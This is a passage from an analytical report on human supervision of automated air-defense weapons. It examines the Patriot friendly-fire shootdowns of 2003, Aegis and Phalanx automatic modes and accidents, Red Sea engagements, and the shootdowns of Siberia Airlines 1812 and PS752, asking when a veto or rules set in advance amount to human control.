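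The crew therefore most likely approved a wrong recommendation. Because the system needed their approval to fire, doing nothing would have kept the missile in its launcher long enough for the target's label to change. The case is strong evidence that people approve what a computer suggests, but weak evidence about how they use a veto. If the battery was instead in automatic mode, the crew had about a minute to object and did not, and critics of supervised fire would have a much better example.

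### The F-16 that attacked a Patriot

On March 24, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and fired a missile at its radar. Nobody was hurt. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the battery's crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover. If that is right, nobody was at the console to use the system's veto, even though the system was officially described as having a human on the loop.

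### The F/A-18, April 2

Patriot crews had seen false missile tracks for weeks. Riggs (2004) reported on them in *Blue On Blue* for a Dallas television station after traveling with a Patriot battalion. Before the invasion, he was in the battalion's operations center in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told Riggs they had just come close to firing on a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but according to an internal Army briefing, nobody had warned units in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the tracks for practice.

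After the Tornado was lost, keeping launchers on standby became standard practice in some units, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). A launcher on standby cannot fire, so the system could stay in automatic mode while commanders took what Hawley calls a "second look" at any target.

Just after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back towards the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from central Iraq. Three accounts, by Central Command, Riggs and Hawley, together give this sequence:

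1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the battalion's control center entered it as a missile track.
2. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported the same thing. Its screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself.
3. The tactical director at the control center gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready."
4. The second battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. As its launchers became ready, the system fired two missiles, and White's jet was destroyed.

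The accounts disagree about what the control center ordered. According to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it ordered the launch. Hawley says that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Riggs's unnamed sources also describe an order to bring up the launchers, followed by an automated launch. If Hawley is right, the accounts could be reconciled, because in automatic mode the order had the effect of a command to fire, whatever the director meant.

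The accounts also differ on what the crews were looking at. Central Command concluded that they had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that electromagnetic interference with the radar had produced a false track, and that when the interceptor reached the area, its seeker found the F/A-18 and no missile. In 2007 he had described the jet as misclassified. The difference affects how much the crew could have discovered, because a misclassified jet would still have been flying at an aircraft's speed, while a false track might have had a missile's speed.

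According to Riggs, the operators could have checked a page of data showing whether the track was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone looked at that page. There is no published figure for how many seconds they had. Bertuccelli gives a total flight time of three to four minutes for one of Iraq's short-range missiles, and the crew would have had only part of that.

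### How standby removed the veto

Keeping the launchers on standby gives the crew time to examine a target. But if the track has already met every other condition for engagement when someone makes the launchers ready again, the system fires at once and the supervisor has no time to object.

Keeping the launchers on standby was therefore an improvised way to require human consent in automatic mode. But the command that gave consent was also the ordinary command to ready the launchers. The director could only keep them unable to fire or let them fire immediately, though he seems to have thought he could ready them without letting them fire. Semi-automatic mode would have allowed this, since the system would have waited for authorization. Commanders presumably stayed with automatic mode because they feared that consent would take too long against a real ballistic missile.

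*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) analyzes the Tornado accident with a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. Leveson holds that accidents most often happen when a controller's picture of a process does not match the process itself. The F/A-18 shootdown fits that description even better than the Tornado accident, because the director misunderstood the weapon as well as the target. Nobody both knew that the order to get ready would cause a launch and had a reason to stop it. The battery's crew presumably knew which mode they were in, but they had no evident reason to question the order while a missile seemed to be heading for them.

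Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so the crew had one remaining chance after launch. The Army board that proposed reprimanding the director thought he had enough evidence at that stage to abort. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

Hawley's objection that the board was judging with hindsight is persuasive about blame. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, which would have made it very hard to establish what the director could have seen in those few seconds. And a man who had not meant to fire would first have had to realize that he had. Blame aside, there is some evidence that a crew could have recognized the error.

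About 100 miles farther south, another battery in the same battalion was tracking White's wingman. Riggs reports that the wingman's symbol also changed to that of an enemy missile and that the crew received orders to launch. The battery's officers waited, examined the flight data and did not fire. They had more time because they were farther from the front. The next day, the crew that had shot down White saw 15 missile tracks at once while out of contact with the battalion. The crew had authority to shoot, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and held their fire.

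These reports come from unnamed sources, and it isn't clear that either battery would have fired without further human action, so they are better evidence of crews withholding consent than of crews using a veto. Still, they suggest that crews with the same equipment and similar training could reject a false label if they had enough time or a fresh reason for doubt. By that standard, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could probably have prevented it. The director could have prevented the second shootdown by leaving the launchers on standby, but after his order there was little anyone could do before the missiles launched.

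### What the 18 percent rate measures

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the war's main combat phase. Nine were against real ballistic missiles and two, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. No missile that Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

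Other ways of counting the same mistakes give very different rates. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The Defense Science Board counted about 60 Patriot fire units, including those of allies, and estimated that they had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If every unit could have seen every sortie once, the total would be about 2.5 million. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), an item about a "60 Minutes" broadcast, reports friendly targets in three of 12 uses, a higher error rate than the Army's. The three appear to include the F-16, which Patriot never fired on.

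| What the rate describes | Figures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Uses against friendly targets, apparently including the F-16 | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Coalition sorties that ended in a Patriot shootdown | 2 of 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible sightings of friendly aircraft that ended in a shootdown | 2 of about 2.5 million | About 1 in 1.2 million |

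Eighteen percent of Patriot engagements in this war were mistakes. That rate depends on how many missiles Iraq fired as well as on how Patriot treated aircraft. If Iraq had fired ten times as many missiles, and Patriot had engaged all 90 while still shooting down two jets, the rate would have been about 2 percent, even though the system treated aircraft no better. With only two mistakes in 11 engagements, chance also matters. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 2 to 52 percent.

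The 2003 Patriot shootdowns do not show how often supervisors fail to stop an automatic weapon. A person probably authorized one of the shots, and another followed a misunderstood order. Counting only shootdowns also leaves out the false tracks that crews saw and did not fire on, which Riggs puts in the hundreds. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of wrong engagements that the system began in automatic mode and the number that somebody stopped, and neither figure is public.

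The low rate of friendly fire per sortie isn't reassuring either, because when friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one, even a very rare error can account for a large share of Patriot launches. The Tornado was the only aircraft the RAF lost in the war.

### Three explanations

The RAF board attributed one accident to many contributing factors, including the broad missile criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, IFF problems on both sides, and the planning of the aircraft's route. It noted that the crew had followed the rules for self-defense. On this account, somebody could have prevented the accident at many points before the symbol appeared.

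The Defense Science Board examined the whole air defense network and found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that American systems did not share and match their tracks well enough. It also thought Patriot's operating philosophy did not suit the war well. Its designers had built it for heavy missile attacks, but its crews faced a few missiles among many friendly aircraft. The board recommended better identification, safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control.

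Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory traced the errors back to the system's design and the crews' training. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without establishing whether people could do that job. Operational tests had revealed problems with classifying tracks, but these findings were not incorporated into training. The Army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. *Machine Failing* (2024) also looks for causes in software development, where contractors do much of the work and military end users have limited input.

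None of the three put the main blame on the crews, but they would start by fixing different things. IFF problems explain much of the Tornado accident but less of the F/A-18 loss. This is especially so if Hawley is right about the false track, because such a track has no aircraft to answer an IFF query.

Better communications might have saved the Tornado too, but in the second accident the links between units added to the error. Central Command found that reports from two batteries and the control center made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Such agreement is much weaker evidence when the reports come from the same type of radar and software. Three independent observers who each make a particular mistake one time in ten will all make it together only one time in a thousand, but if a single fault misleads them all, they may agree every time. A shared air picture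 is a stronger safeguard when it includes other kinds of sensors, such as those on radar planes and warships.

The laboratory's explanation fits both accidents, since both crews had learned to trust the label. But it would also fit almost any mistake made with an automated system, and it does not explain why the southern battery waited. Besides training, the time available and recent experience of false tracks seem to have mattered.

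After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense. Its controllers now had to authorize every shot, which Hawley says took too long to be practical against many ballistic missiles. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war, so it shot down no more friendly aircraft, but Iraq fired no further ballistic missiles that would have shown how much the new rule weakened the defense against them.

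## Aegis and Phalanx automatic modes: control through settings made in advance

Captains of Aegis ships have much more say in how the computer uses automatic fire than Patriot crews, who could do little more than switch it on or off. Before a voyage, captains approve rules that set what the computer may do against each kind of target. A captain can, for example, require consent before the system fires at aircraft but let it fire automatically at missiles. This makes Aegis the best case for examining whether settings made in advance can amount to control of a weapon.

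The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a system automated "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. Scharre's *Army of None* gives the fullest public account of how crews use that automation. Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, where its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, had sailors demonstrate each mode on a simulator.

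### Four settings

A computer called Command and Decision governs the ship's radar and weapons. It has four settings for engagements.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track | Direct the engagement and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decide to fire |
| Auto SM | Carries out more of the engagement process | Take a positive action before launch |
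| Auto-Special | Fires at any threat that meets its parameters | Nothing, except to stop it |

Only Auto-Special puts the person on the loop. The other two automated settings require consent despite their names, so an Aegis ship reported to be using "automatic" doctrine may not have been able to fire by itself.

In the demonstration, a manual shot took well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time to fire by more than half, and in Auto-Special the missiles left within what Scharre calls "a handful of heartbeats". The slow missile in the earlier example reaches the last useful launch point 59 seconds after detection, so a crew could probably engage it manually. The fast one reaches that point in 17 seconds, which might be too soon even for Semi-Auto. However, the demonstration used single simulated targets, and the sailors knew they were coming.

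Galluch said manual control works well against one or two threats, but the ten or twelve people on watch can miss an incoming missile if they are also controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting small boats. He did not conclude that the automation should always be on, and had spent months at a time in the Gulf with no weapons doctrine active, though he kept it tested and ready.

### Who writes the rules and who can fire

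A doctrine statement specifies which tracks Command and Decision acts on and which setting it uses. One statement might apply Auto SM to aircraft and another Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning. The ship's officers and senior enlisted specialists start writing these statements months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region and the missions they expect, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew runs the statements with the weapons disabled to check whether anything in the area would cause the weapons to fire in peacetime.

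Crews prepare one group of statements for when they have time to evaluate each threat, and another for saturation attacks. The captain can activate a whole group with one button. Only the captain has this authority, unless the captain delegates it in writing to the tactical action officer on watch.

Scharre contrasts this with Patriot in 2003, when operators used rules that others had written years before. A 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training made the decision in the first shootdown, whereas Galluch had 18 years' experience when he took command of the destroyer USS Ramage. In Scharre's view, Aegis automation reflects the captain's intent, while Patriot's reflected that of its designers. This slightly overstates the difference, because an Aegis captain's rules still depend on sensors and software that other people designed.

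The ship also has a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch. While the key is out or the light is red, no voltage can reach the weapons. When an officer turns the key to green, the weapons can fire. During the Auto-Special demonstration, the tactical action officer kept the key at red until the target was on the screen, turned it to green for the shot, and then immediately turned it back to red.

Scharre took this as a sign that the crew did not trust the automation. It also meant that no missile could launch until an officer had seen the track and turned the key, so he was giving consent just as he would by pressing a fire button. Patriot commanders tried to get the same effect by holding launchers on standby, but Galluch's team knew exactly what turning the key would do. In a saturation attack, the officer would presumably have to leave the key at green, and only then would he have a full veto,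 because missiles would launch unless he stopped them.

The sailors could also intervene after launch. In a final demonstration, Galluch ordered them to abort a missile that Auto-Special had fired, and they destroyed it in flight within a few seconds.

### One rule and three tracks

Scharre's examples sort targets by type, such as aircraft or cruise missile. A computer has to infer the type from what its sensors measure, so a usable rule needs values for things like speed, height and bearing. Suppose a captain approves this invented statement, which tells the system to fire automatically at any track that meets all six conditions:

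- it is on a bearing between 030 and 120 degrees, the direction of a hostile coast;
- it is below 300 meters;
- it is faster than 200 m/s;
- its course will bring it within 2 km of the ship;
- it has not answered any IFF query;
- it is less than 15 km away.

Three objects approach on different days. The third is a friendly jet damaged by ground fire. Its pilot is staying low to avoid further fire on the way back to the carrier, and its transponder no longer works.

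| Condition | Missile | Airliner | Damaged friendly jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing | 075°: met | 060°: met | 080°: met |
| Height | 4 m: met | 3,000 m: not met | 60 m: met |
| Speed | 300 m/s: met | 180 m/s: not met | 220 m/s: met |
| Course | Straight at the ship: met | Directly overhead: met | Passes 1 km away: met |
| IFF | No reply: met | Civilian code: not met | No reply: met |
| Result at 15 km | Fires | Holds fire | Fires |

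The airliner has a wide margin of safety because it would be too high and too slow to match the rule even if its transponder failed. Scharre argues on similar grounds that well-written doctrine should not have fired at Iran Air Flight 655. But only an IFF reply would have kept the friendly jet from matching the rule, and one electrical fault took that reply away. A missing reply similarly left the RAF Tornado exposed to Patriot's broad missile criteria in 2003.

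The captain could tighten the rule. A minimum speed of 250 m/s would spare the jet but let a slower missile through. A ceiling of 30 meters would also spare it, but the system might then ignore a missile that dives on the ship from above. He could instead require consent in the sector through which friendly aircraft return and keep automatic fire elsewhere, which an all-or-nothing mode does not allow. Requiring consent would slow the response to a missile from that direction, and he would have to anticipate the damaged jet.

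The distance at which the rule allows fire also determines how long a supervisor has to object before launch. If the system fires as soon as a track crosses that limit, the veto window becomes

*W* = (*D* − *R*) / *v* − *c*

where *R* is the range limit and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. With the radar at 16 meters and 10 seconds for classification, the missiles again appear at 24.7 km. The jet flies higher and appears at about 48 km.

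| Range limit | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s | Damaged jet at 220 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 6 s | None | 119 s |
| 15 km | 22 s | 1 s | 142 s |
| 11 km | 36 s | 6 s | 160 s |

A closer limit gives the supervisor more time to decide but leaves less time for a second shot. At 11 km, the fast missile is less than a second from the last point at which a launch against it is useful.

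Under any of these limits, the crew has at least about two minutes to deal with the jet, enough time to ask the carrier whether one of its aircraft is overdue. A supervisor could catch this error if the display marks tracks that are about to meet the rule and someone is watching it. These safeguards are less likely to help if the captain has switched to saturation doctrine because missiles are arriving at the same time.

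### Phalanx

Phalanx gives its supervisor less opportunity to intervene. Once a crew enables it, the gun searches for targets with its own radar, tracks them and opens fire by itself. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* gives its maximum rate of fire as 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. At that rate, a supervisor who sees the gun start firing at the wrong object will stop it after about 75 rounds if they react in one second, or about 225 if they take three.

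To prevent the first round, the supervisor has to recognize the mistake before the gun fires, or the crew has to keep the gun disabled while friendly ships and aircraft are in its line of fire.

Three accidents show different ways such a shot can happen. On October 11, 1989, the amphibious ships USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima were holding a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Fire from El Paso's Phalanx hit Iwo Jima, killing the ship's navigator and injuring another sailor. In its first statements, the Navy attributed the casualties to "unidentified objects" from the gun but did not establish whether the cause was the gun, its setting or an order.

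The clearest case of a Phalanx firing by itself at something that was not a threat occurred on February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War. The battleship USS Missouri had released chaff to decoy missiles. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a short burst at the chaff. About four rounds struck Missouri. One went through a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

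Accounts of the cause differ. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* places the burst during a real Iraqi missile attack and says the gun "malfunctioned", without explaining how. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that afternoon. In that version, a British destroyer saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned of an incoming missile, Missouri released chaff, and Jarrett's gun locked on to it.

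Chaff drifts slowly, so a gun that measures speed should have rejected it, which suggests a malfunction. If the chaff somehow met the gun's criteria, the fault lay in those criteria and in leaving the gun on automatic with a friendly ship in the line of fire. Either way, the burst was over so quickly that a person would have had to intervene before it began.

The Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down a US Navy A-6 attack jet with its Phalanx gun on June 4, 1996, during an exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The jet was towing a target for the gun. Both airmen ejected and survived. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, officials first suspected a mechanical failure but later found that the cause was human error.

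American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said the tow cable was only 100 meters long. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, the target trailed it by about 23 seconds if the American figure was right, or 0.6 seconds if the Japanese figure was. A crew could wait 23 seconds before releasing the gun, but nobody could reliably pick the right moment within 0.6 seconds. If the Japanese figure was correct, the people who planned the exercise were also at fault.

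| | El Paso, 1989 | Jarrett, 1991 | Yugiri, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Unknown | Automatic | Unknown |
| Last to act before firing | Unknown | The gun | Probably the crew |
| Where the error arose | Unknown | The gun or its setting | A person's action |
| Time to prevent it | Unknown | Unknown before the burst; almost none after it began | 0.6 to 23 seconds between jet and target |
| Information that could have reversed it | Iwo Jima's position | Missouri's position and its use of chaff | The presence of a jet ahead of the target |

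The three accidents cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because only Jarrett's gun is known to have been in automatic mode and there is no public count of the hours that crews have left Phalanx enabled without incident. But in all three, the people on board could have known that a friendly ship or aircraft was nearby, and the most dependable way to use that knowledge was to keep the gun from firing in that direction.

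### The Red Sea, 2023 to 2025

The largest recent test of these systems began on October 19, 2023, when the destroyer USS Carney shot down missiles and drones that Yemen's Houthi movement had launched. Over the next 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles than in the previous 30 years, according to Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles*.

*Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) reports that the Navy fired 220 missiles and 160 five-inch shells over 380 separate engagements, citing figures given in January 2025 by Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces. The 380 is probably the number of rounds fired rather than engagements, since 220 and 160 add up to 380. The War Zone's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* treats the figures that way. It separately reports that ships, aircraft and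 submarines together engaged more than 400 drones and missiles.

McLane also said ships were using about two rounds for each incoming missile. Some crews faced several targets in one fight. Carney destroyed 14 drones on December 16, 2023, according to the White House's *President Trump Is Standing Up to Terrorism and Protecting International Commerce* (2025). McLane credited the destroyer USS Spruance with destroying six missiles and seven drones in a single fight.

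Carney's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that his crew took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" to decide whether a missile was inbound and within range of their weapons, and then make sure that nobody was on deck. Task & Purpose published his remarks at the end of a deployment with 51 engagements. US Fleet Forces Command recounts that on the day of the first engagement, a sailor in his quarters heard an order to clear the weather decks and immediately afterwards the sound of missiles leaving the ship.

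Robertson's questions are ones a person asks before consenting to a shot, and his figures are close to the speeds Scharre saw in the modes that require consent, but Robertson did not say which mode Carney used. Watermolen (2025) says in *The shield of the fleet*, a Navy article, that Aegis operators select a weapon and the computer then calculates the intercept, but that describes the system in general, not this campaign. Clearing the deck also matters for automatic fire, because a captain who lets the computer launch without further orders has to get people out of the way first.

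The closest known call came on January 30, 2024. CENTCOM (2024), the US command for the region, announced that the destroyer USS Gravely had shot down an anti-ship cruise missile, but did not name the weapon it used. A senior defense official then confirmed to Military Times (2024) that Gravely had used Phalanx and that the missile had come within a nautical mile, but would not explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped it. Earlier intercepts were at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*.

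*US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 km/h, or 306 m/s. At that speed, the missile was about six seconds from the ship at one nautical mile, compared with 42 seconds at eight miles. Six seconds left very little time for someone to find the missile, decide and fire, so Phalanx was probably in automatic mode, though the Navy has not said so. If it was, somebody on Gravely had enabled it in time, which nobody on USS Stark did in 1987. That decision would have mattered far more than anything a supervisor could have done in the last six seconds.

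This is good evidence that preparing an automatic weapon in advance can save a ship. It does not show how well a supervisor's veto works, because the target was a real missile and letting the gun fire was correct. The Navy's totals do not show this either, because they do not separate automatic engagements from those a person authorized, or record how often a supervisor stopped one. During the same campaign, in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

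### When setting limits is controlling

Navies already have a similar arrangement between people. The Australian Army Research Centre describes "command by veto", also called command by negation, in which an officer lets a subordinate act within defined limits but stays present to overrule him. The senior officer still controls the ship under this arrangement. By the same standard, a captain who approves a doctrine statement and stays in the room also controls the weapon.

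The comparison holds as long as the ship meets situations the captain foresaw, including risks he recognized and accepted. For example, a captain may know that a silent friendly jet could match his rule but keep the rule because missiles are the greater danger. He has then made a decision, good or bad, about that jet.

Control through settings made in advance fails when an object the commander never considered fits the rule, because the computer applies the rule where a subordinate would ask for orders. For such cases, Bode and Watts are right to reject the common assumption that strict limits on air defense systems amount to meaningful human control.

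How often a rule fails this way depends partly on how well crews can discover such objects beforehand. By running doctrine with the weapons disabled, they will find an airliner that matches a rule, because airliners fly in peacetime, but they will rarely find a damaged jet or another ship's chaff. Scharre acknowledges that these tests cannot reproduce war, and adds that an enemy who finds a weakness in an automated system can exploit it until a person notices. For example, an enemy who worked out the invented rule's minimum speed could send slower drones.

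Scharre nevertheless sees Aegis as evidence that careful organizations can run dangerous automation safely. He wrote that nothing like the Vincennes shootdown had happened in the nearly 30 years since. Hawley, whom he interviewed, credited costly training, leaders who feared a repetition and crews who used the system every day at sea. That record matters, but it comes mostly from ships that were not under attack and that, if Galluch's practice was typical, had no weapons doctrine active most of the time. It is better evidence of restraint in switching on automatic fire than of how well supervisors manage it once it is running.

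In the Red Sea, the Navy was able to correct its settings under combat conditions. McLane said that analyzing a ship's data took about 40 days after the first engagement, but by January 2025 took 48 hours, plus a few more for final checks. Sometimes the analysts found a software problem and sent specialists to the ship, and sometimes they found that sailors needed to practice pressing the right buttons. A captain could therefore learn within days that a rule had matched the wrong kind of object and change it before the next attack, but the analysis would come too late to protect people aboard an aircraft that had already been hit.

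## Airliners shot down by crews who fired by hand

When a person must order every shot, a computer cannot fire on the wrong aircraft because it matches a stored rule, but the person may still choose the wrong aircraft. Since 2001, military air defenses have hit at least four airliners, killing 590 people, and a crew launched the missile in at least three of those cases. The shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 also resulted from a human decision to fire.

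### Siberia Airlines Flight 1812

On October 4, 2001, a Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk, at 36,000 feet over the Black Sea, with 66 passengers and 12 crew. The crew of an Armenian airliner saw it explode, according to RFE/RL (2001). It fell into the sea about 185 km from the Russian city of Adler, and everyone aboard died.

Ukrainian forces were holding a live-fire exercise at Opuk, in Crimea, that day. They were firing the S-200, a Soviet-designed long-range surface-to-air missile, at a drone. According to FlightGlobal, Russian investigators initially concluded that an S-200 had missed the drone and homed in on the airliner.

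The missile's guidance makes such an error possible. A radar on the ground illuminates the target, and the missile steers towards the reflections. An airliner far beyond the drone, but in roughly the same direction from the radar, may reflect the same beam. If the missile loses the drone, it can then home in on the airliner. Later accounts put the airliner roughly 250 km beyond the drone. At an assumed average speed of 1,500 m/s, the missile would have taken nearly three minutes to cover that distance.

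The crew had therefore been right to fire at the drone, but the missile hit an aircraft that nobody had chosen. Requiring a person's consent to fire did not prevent this because the error arose after launch. The organizers could have kept civil traffic out of the missile's full range, including the area behind the target. The operators might also have switched off the illuminating radar once the missile had passed the drone, which would have left it without reflections to follow. It is not publicly known whether they realized the missile was still flying or could see the airliner on their screens.

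Ukraine was slow to accept what had happened. A Ukrainian naval official confirmed that a missile had hit the aircraft by accident, but the defense ministry denied that its forces could have done so, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian plane crash*. Investigators then reported finding apparent S-200 parts in the wreckage, and shrapnel damage also suggested a missile strike, according to FlightGlobal. On October 12, Russian and Ukrainian officials said that a missile had caused the crash, according to ABC News' *Russian and Ukrainian Officials* (2001). The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Tupolev TU-154M in the in Black Sea* reports that Ukraine's president confirmed this about two days later.

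The investigating commission ruled out a fault in the aircraft and attributed the crash to "force majeure", the legal term for an event beyond anyone's control, FlightGlobal reported. That term fits the missile's behavior after it missed its target better than it fits the decision to fire towards an air route. Ukraine paid the victims' relatives $15.6 million between 2003 and 2005, according to the Kyiv Post, which works out at $200,000 for each person killed. The payments did not settle who was legally responsible, and the airline sued Ukraine's defense ministry and treasury in 2004 for the loss of the aircraft. Ukrainian courts eventually ruled against the airline.

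### Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752

At about 02:00 on January 8, 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American and allied troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Expecting a counterattack, Iran moved mobile air defense units to positions around Tehran. One was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries short-range missiles and its own radars. At 06:12, Flight PS752, a Boeing 737, took off from Imam Khomeini International Airport. The Tor's operator shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard.

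Iran published its early findings in the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) and followed them with a final report in March 2021. That June, a team of Canadian public servants with access to classified intelligence examined Iran's account in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). The team found no reason to doubt these times, which come from Iran's final report:

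| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects a target |
| 06:14:19 | He tries to report it to a coordination center |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The missile detonates near the aircraft |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

The operator had 43 seconds between detecting the aircraft and firing, almost as long as the supervisor has against the slow missile in the earlier example. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had 10 seconds to decide. Hajizadeh may have meant only the last part of the engagement, since 20 seconds passed between the attempted report and the launch. The operator had another 17 seconds after launch. Missile experts told the Canadian team that the Tor steers its missile by radar commands, so he could probably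 have prevented the hit by cutting off guidance at any point before the missile arrived.

#### What the operator saw

According to Iranian investigators, the first error was that the Tor's crew failed to realign it correctly with north after the vehicle was moved, so it displayed every object at the wrong bearing. The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran put the bearing error at 107 degrees, which the final report changed to 105.

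The airliner was southeast of the Tor, on a bearing of 143 degrees, and flying northwest. The operator's screen showed it to the southwest, on a bearing of 250 degrees, and flying northeast, so an aircraft that had just left Tehran's airport looked like one arriving from the direction of Iraq. Hajizadeh said the air defense network had warned its units several times that night of incoming cruise missiles.

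But the misalignment changed only the apparent direction of the aircraft, not its speed or climb. Experts consulted by the Government of Canada said it should not have made a climbing airliner look like an approaching cruise missile in those respects. The Canadian team did not know how precisely this Tor displayed altitude, so it could not say how obvious the climb was.

Other checks may have been of limited use. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian IFF equipment can use a different radio band from civilian transponders, and the team could not establish what equipment this unit had. A Tor can carry a television camera, which might have shown the aircraft's flashing lights, although it was dark and the aircraft was close to the horizon. Some countries with older systems mark civilian air routes on the radar display by hand. Nobody outside Iran knows whether the operator tried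 any of these checks.

It is also unclear what the rest of the crew did. A Tor usually has a crew of three or four, including a commander, but Iran's account covers only the operator. The Canadian team obtained unconfirmed information that the operator may have been an instructor on the system. If so, inexperience with the equipment is a less likely explanation.

#### The call that did not get through

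Iran's rules required the operator to get permission from the coordination center before firing, and to hold fire if he could not reach it. The center's recordings do not contain his report, and he fired without receiving an answer.

The operator's call to the coordination center might have exposed the error if it had gone through. Janes points out that the center had cleared the flight and might have noticed that the Tor was placing it in the wrong part of the sky. Iran had begun requiring military approval for departures that morning to protect civilian aircraft from its own defenses, and PS752 had received it about 20 minutes before the operator tried to report. But the operator did not necessarily know about the approval, which could protect the aircraft only if someone passed the information on to him.

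Iran's rules therefore required two people to agree before a launch, which is stricter than ordinary semi-automatic fire. The operator could still launch without the second person's consent. A technical lock that only the center could release would have enforced the rule, but it would also have left the Tor unable to defend itself or Tehran if an attack cut its communications. Iran instead relied on the operator to obey the rule. Hajizadeh said that "fingers were hovering over buttons" that night.

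The second missile required another decision. The operator saw the target still moving after the first missile detonated and fired again 30 seconds after his first shot. He used that time to check whether he had hit the target, but there is no evidence that he reconsidered what it was. This resembles the "scenario fulfillment" that Arkin described, although nobody has published an interview with the operator that would show what he was thinking.

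Iranian investigators describe a chain of four events: the misalignment, the failed message, the wrong identification and the unauthorized launch. They say the aircraft would have survived if any one of them had not happened. The misalignment and the failed message would have been just as dangerous with an automatic weapon that relied on the same bearings and radio link.

#### The open airspace

Iranian authorities recognized that their defenses might mistake civilian aircraft for attackers. They rated the risk very high for flights crossing the border with Iraq, high on four air routes in western Iran, and low for departures from Tehran. Air traffic controllers stopped using the western routes at about 05:15, about three hours after the missile launch, but left Tehran open.

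Nine flights had left the airport that day before PS752, and 21 had arrived. Iran issued no warning to airlines before the shootdown, and its first notices about the western restrictions came at 09:19 and 10:23. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had banned American carriers from Tehran's airspace at 03:40 because of the risk of misidentification, but Ukraine was not on the FAA's distribution list. FlightGlobal notes that no other airline with departures from the airport that day had restricted its flights, so it is hard to argue that the Ukrainian airline overlooked a danger its competitors had seen.

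### Where Canada rejects Iran's account

The Canadian team accepted the core of Iran's account. It thought the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, had no information contradicting Iran's claim that he fired without permission, and found no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot down the flight. It objected to Iran's account of how the error arose and who else could have stopped it.

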